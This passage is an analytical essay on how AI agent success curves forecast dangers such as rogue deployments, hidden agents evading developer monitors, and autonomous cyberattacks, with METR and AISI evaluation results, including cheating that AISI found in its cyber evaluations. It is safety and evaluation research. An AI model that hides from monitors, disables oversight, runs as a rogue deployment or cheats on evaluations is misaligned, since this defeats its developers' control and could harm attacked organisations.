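METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) addresses the different question of whether agents inside AI companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the evidence on capabilities included six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies. Agents completed projects that take people weeks when progress was easy to verify, but they were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting an opponent's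 actions, a difference that a single time horizon does not capture.

OpenAI's safety framework rates a model's cyber risk as "Critical", its highest level, if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The definition doesn't specify a task length or a success rate, so it is unclear whether a model that succeeds once in 100 attempts qualifies. The answer determines which part of the success curve matters.

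### Which tail matters for which danger

The short-task tail matters when one error ends the attempt. An agent hiding from its developer has to perform many ordinary actions, any of which could expose it. A METR researcher who played such an agent inside Anthropic disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. But monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, and they can often read the AI equivalent of those notes, a model's written reasoning.

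Suppose a hidden agent has to complete 100 different five-minute tasks without failing any. To have a 50% chance of completing them all, it needs a 99.3% chance of completing each one. The 50% time horizon needed for this reliability ranges from 8 hours on the exponential curve to 180 hours on the Weibull.

Even a low success rate on long tasks matters when an attacker can easily try again and one success is enough to cause the harm. An attacker might accept a 5% chance of completing a month-long (167-hour) operation. An AI would reach that chance with a 50% time horizon of 39 hours on the exponential curve, 15 hours on the Weibull and 3 hours on the log-logistic.

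| 50% horizon needed for | Exponential | Weibull | Log-logistic | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An even chance of 100 five-minute tasks without a failure | 8 h | 180 h | 73 h | 21 h |
| A 5% chance on one 167-hour task | 39 h | 15 h | 3 h | 4 h |

At a four-month doubling time, the log-logistic gives a 5% chance of completing a month-long task nine months earlier than the Weibull and 15 months earlier than the exponential. At a seven-month doubling time, the gaps are 16 and 26 months. Agents reached the 3-hour horizon that the log-logistic requires for this 5% chance in late 2025, and the 39-hour horizon that the exponential requires only recently. Under all three distributions, the newest agents therefore have at least about a 5% chance of completing a month-long task if it resembles those in METR's tests.

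An agent with a 40-hour horizon is already reliable enough for the 100 short tasks under the exponential curve, but it needs about three more months of progress under the log-logistic and nine under the Weibull. These dates are probably too early for real operations, given METR's view that agents do better on benchmarks than in practice.

The exponential gives the earliest date for the danger that depends on reliability and the latest date for the danger that depends on rare success. METR's results cannot distinguish between the log-logistic and the Weibull, but the log-logistic gives an earlier date in both cases, so an evaluator who wants to avoid underestimating danger should use the log-logistic.

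However, the log-logistic's prediction for very rare success is hard to believe. It implies that a GPT-4-era model with a 5-minute horizon would complete about one in 270 month-long tasks. To complete one in 1,000 such tasks, a model would need a horizon of 49 seconds under the log-logistic and 3.6 hours under the Weibull, a gap of 32 months at a four-month doubling time. The log-logistic is useful as an upper bound on danger, but not as the most likely estimate that far from the data.

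Both tails matter for automating AI research. If a company can check a result quickly, for example by measuring how fast a training program runs, agents can try many ideas and keep the rare good one. If checking takes a researcher hours, the company gains little unless the agents are reliable enough to need almost no review.

### What a thousand attempts are worth

Consider a task 40 times as long as the agent's horizon, such as a 160-hour task for an agent with a 4-hour horizon. If the agent has a chance p of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

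1 − (1 − p)^n.

On the log-logistic curve, p is 6.3%, so 11 attempts give an even chance of at least one success, and 1,000 make it practically certain. On the Weibull curve, p is 0.18%, and 1,000 attempts give an 83% chance. On the exponential curve, 1,000 attempts give about one chance in a billion.

But attempts at the same task are far from independent, since METR's agents tend to get the same result every time. A simple model of this uses the correlation ρ between two runs of one task. Let the agent always succeed on a share ρp of tasks and always fail on a share ρ(1 − p). On the rest, each run is independent and succeeds with probability p. The chance of at least one success is then

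ρp + (1 − ρ)(1 − (1 − p)^n).

Setting the correlation ρ to two thirds and p to one half reproduces GPT-5's results near its horizon. The table uses the same correlation, and then a higher one, for the much longer task.

| Chance of success on a task 40 times h | Exponential | Weibull | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1 in 10¹² | 0.18% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 independent attempts | 1 in a billion | 83% | nearly 100% |
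| 1,000 attempts, two thirds of tasks always or never solved | below 1 in a billion | 28% | 38% |
| 1,000 attempts, 90% of tasks always or never solved | below 1 in a billion | 8% | 16% |

Correlation between attempts removes most of the benefit of retries and brings the Weibull and log-logistic closer together. Under the log-logistic, with two thirds of the tasks fixed, even unlimited attempts could not raise the chance of success above 38%.

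Nobody has measured the correlation on tasks this long. Zhao's model of task difficulty, described earlier, gives another estimate. If the success curve is log-logistic and each task has a constant hazard, at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds on about 26% of tasks. If the hazard within each task rises instead (k = 2), the figure is about 14%.

Even these reduced benefits are equivalent to months of progress. On the log-logistic curve, raising the success rate of a single attempt from 6.3% to 16% would require a horizon four times as long, which would take eight months at a four-month doubling time. Reaching 38% would take 17 months.

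In a related calculation for its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR built a "composite" agent from the results of whichever agent did best on each task. The composite's horizon was about 10 hours, nearly four times that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. This overstates what anyone could achieve in one attempt, because METR chose the best agent after seeing the results, and some of those runs may have involved cheating. But someone who can recognise a success can also choose after seeing the results and discard the failures.

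Extra attempts help an attacker much more when any target will do than when the target is a particular power station, because repeated runs on the same target can be correlated. If the agent tries 1,000 different companies once each, the expected number of successes is 1,000 × p regardless of that correlation. That is 63 companies on the log-logistic curve and about two on the Weibull.

Detection can also limit the number of attempts. Suppose that each failure carries a chance q of ending the whole campaign. With independent attempts, the chance of succeeding before that happens is

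p/(p + (1 − p)q).

If q is 1%, this is 87% on the log-logistic and 15% on the Weibull. If q is 10%, the figures fall to 40% and 2%. Better detection therefore reduces the danger from rare successes without making any individual attack harder, although it helps less if defenders can't shut down an agent after finding it.

### Testing for the danger directly

A sceptic could object that this extrapolation is unnecessary, because an evaluator can give an agent the dangerous task and see whether it succeeds. OpenAI already does this for cyberattacks. In its assessment of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a score of 100% on a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks. On a newer set of 20 vulnerabilities, the model also discovered and used two that nobody had disclosed.

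The best recent example comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built without a planned way in and reviewed for security weaknesses. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

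This is much better evidence of whether these models can take over such a network than any time horizon is. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, so a thousand attempts at that price would cost about $50,000. Thesis9 also notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions might not do as well.

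However, the test gave little warning. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026, and by 28 September AISI was publishing other tests of GPT-6 Astra. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected Zero Energy to last "for a lot longer".

A jump from no successes to all successes looks incompatible with a smooth curve. GPT-6 Astra's 12 passes in 12 runs imply a success rate of at least 78%, at 95% confidence. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 runs, its failures imply a rate of at most 22%. METR's lowest estimate of Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours, and reports put Astra's at about 40 hours. On the 4-hour agent's log-logistic curve, that increase in horizon would raise a 22% success rate to only 42%, well below 78%.

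But the log-logistic curve describes an average over many tasks, and Zero Energy is a single task. Repeated runs on one task tend to agree, so success on it can change much faster than the average, which can stay smooth if sudden jumps on different tasks happen at different times. In Zhao's model, the same increase in horizon raises success on one task from 22% to 65% if the hazard is constant, and to 89% if k is 2.

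Tests that contain many tasks show a more gradual change between the same two models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI security, reports results on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate on medium challenges rose from 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 30% for GPT-6 Astra, and the rate on hard ones rose from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved an elite challenge.

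The log-logistic curve implies that the increase in time horizon from 11.3 to 40 hours should multiply the odds of success by about 2.5. The odds rose 2.4-fold on the medium challenges and 3.1-fold on the hard ones. This agreement may be partly luck, because METR measured the two horizons on different suites and neither suite is purely about cybersecurity. But on the challenges Irregular labelled easy, success rose from 14% to 63%, a tenfold increase in the odds. GPT-5.6 Sol had done slightly worse on these than on the hard ones, so the labels did not match how difficult the challenges were for that model.

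All-or-nothing scoring can also hide progress. "The Last Ones", an earlier AISI network, requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished, while Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 on average and finished in 3 of 10 attempts. If AISI had counted only complete takeovers, Opus 4.6 would have scored the same as a model that completed no steps.

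Smooth curves poorly predict when agents will first succeed at a particular dangerous task, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. If time horizons double every four months, Moss's estimate of this variation implies that success on a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length comes nine months later than the curve predicts, and success on a task one standard deviation easier comes nine months earlier. This uncertainty would remain even if we knew the right curve exactly. It is as large as the gap between the Weibull and log-logistic forecasts of when agents will have a 5% chance of success on month-long work.

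A collection of different tests gives more warning than one very hard test. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the average success rate across month-long tasks takes 14 months to rise from 5% to 50% on the Weibull curve and 23 months on the log-logistic. On a single task with k = 2, the same rise takes about four months. By the 3/n rule, an evaluator would need about 60 different tasks to be 95% sure of seeing at least one success when the average success rate is 5%.

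Small direct tests can also give false reassurance. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max two software projects that it estimated would take a person more than 20 hours, and the model failed all five attempts at each. A log-logistic curve with the 4-hour agent's shape and this model's horizon predicts about 19% success on a 20-hour task. At that rate, all five attempts at a project would fail more than a third of the time, even if the attempts were independent. The result is therefore compatible with both the log-logistic and the exponential, which predicts 0.6% success.

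AISI's time-horizon estimates for cyber tasks show how quickly a task suite can become too easy. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that 80% horizons had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its earlier estimate of 8 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Only six tasks in the suite take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI says its tasks are too short to determine how sharply these models' reliability would fall on longer ones.

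AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep the models comparable. Without that limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. In its tests on simulated networks, it allowed up to 100 million tokens and found that performance would probably keep improving with more. A direct test therefore measures what an agent can do with a particular number of tokens, and an attacker may have more. Cheating, which AISI has found in all of its cyber capability evaluations, could instead make the results overstate an agent's ability.

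Direct tests also provide little evidence about months-long projects. Someone has to build a realistic project and judge the result, which is a bigger obstacle than the agent's working time, since the agent may need only hours or days. METR points out that most months-long human work requires collaboration, whereas all the tasks in its suite are self-contained. So it is unclear whether an agent with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could do that person's whole job alone.

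Teams of agents could change which tail matters. If one agent reliably catches another's mistakes before they have consequences, the team can retry steps that would have ended a single agent's attempt, so each member can be less reliable. But a team hiding from its developer takes more actions that monitors might notice. We can't tell from a single agent's time horizon which effect is larger.
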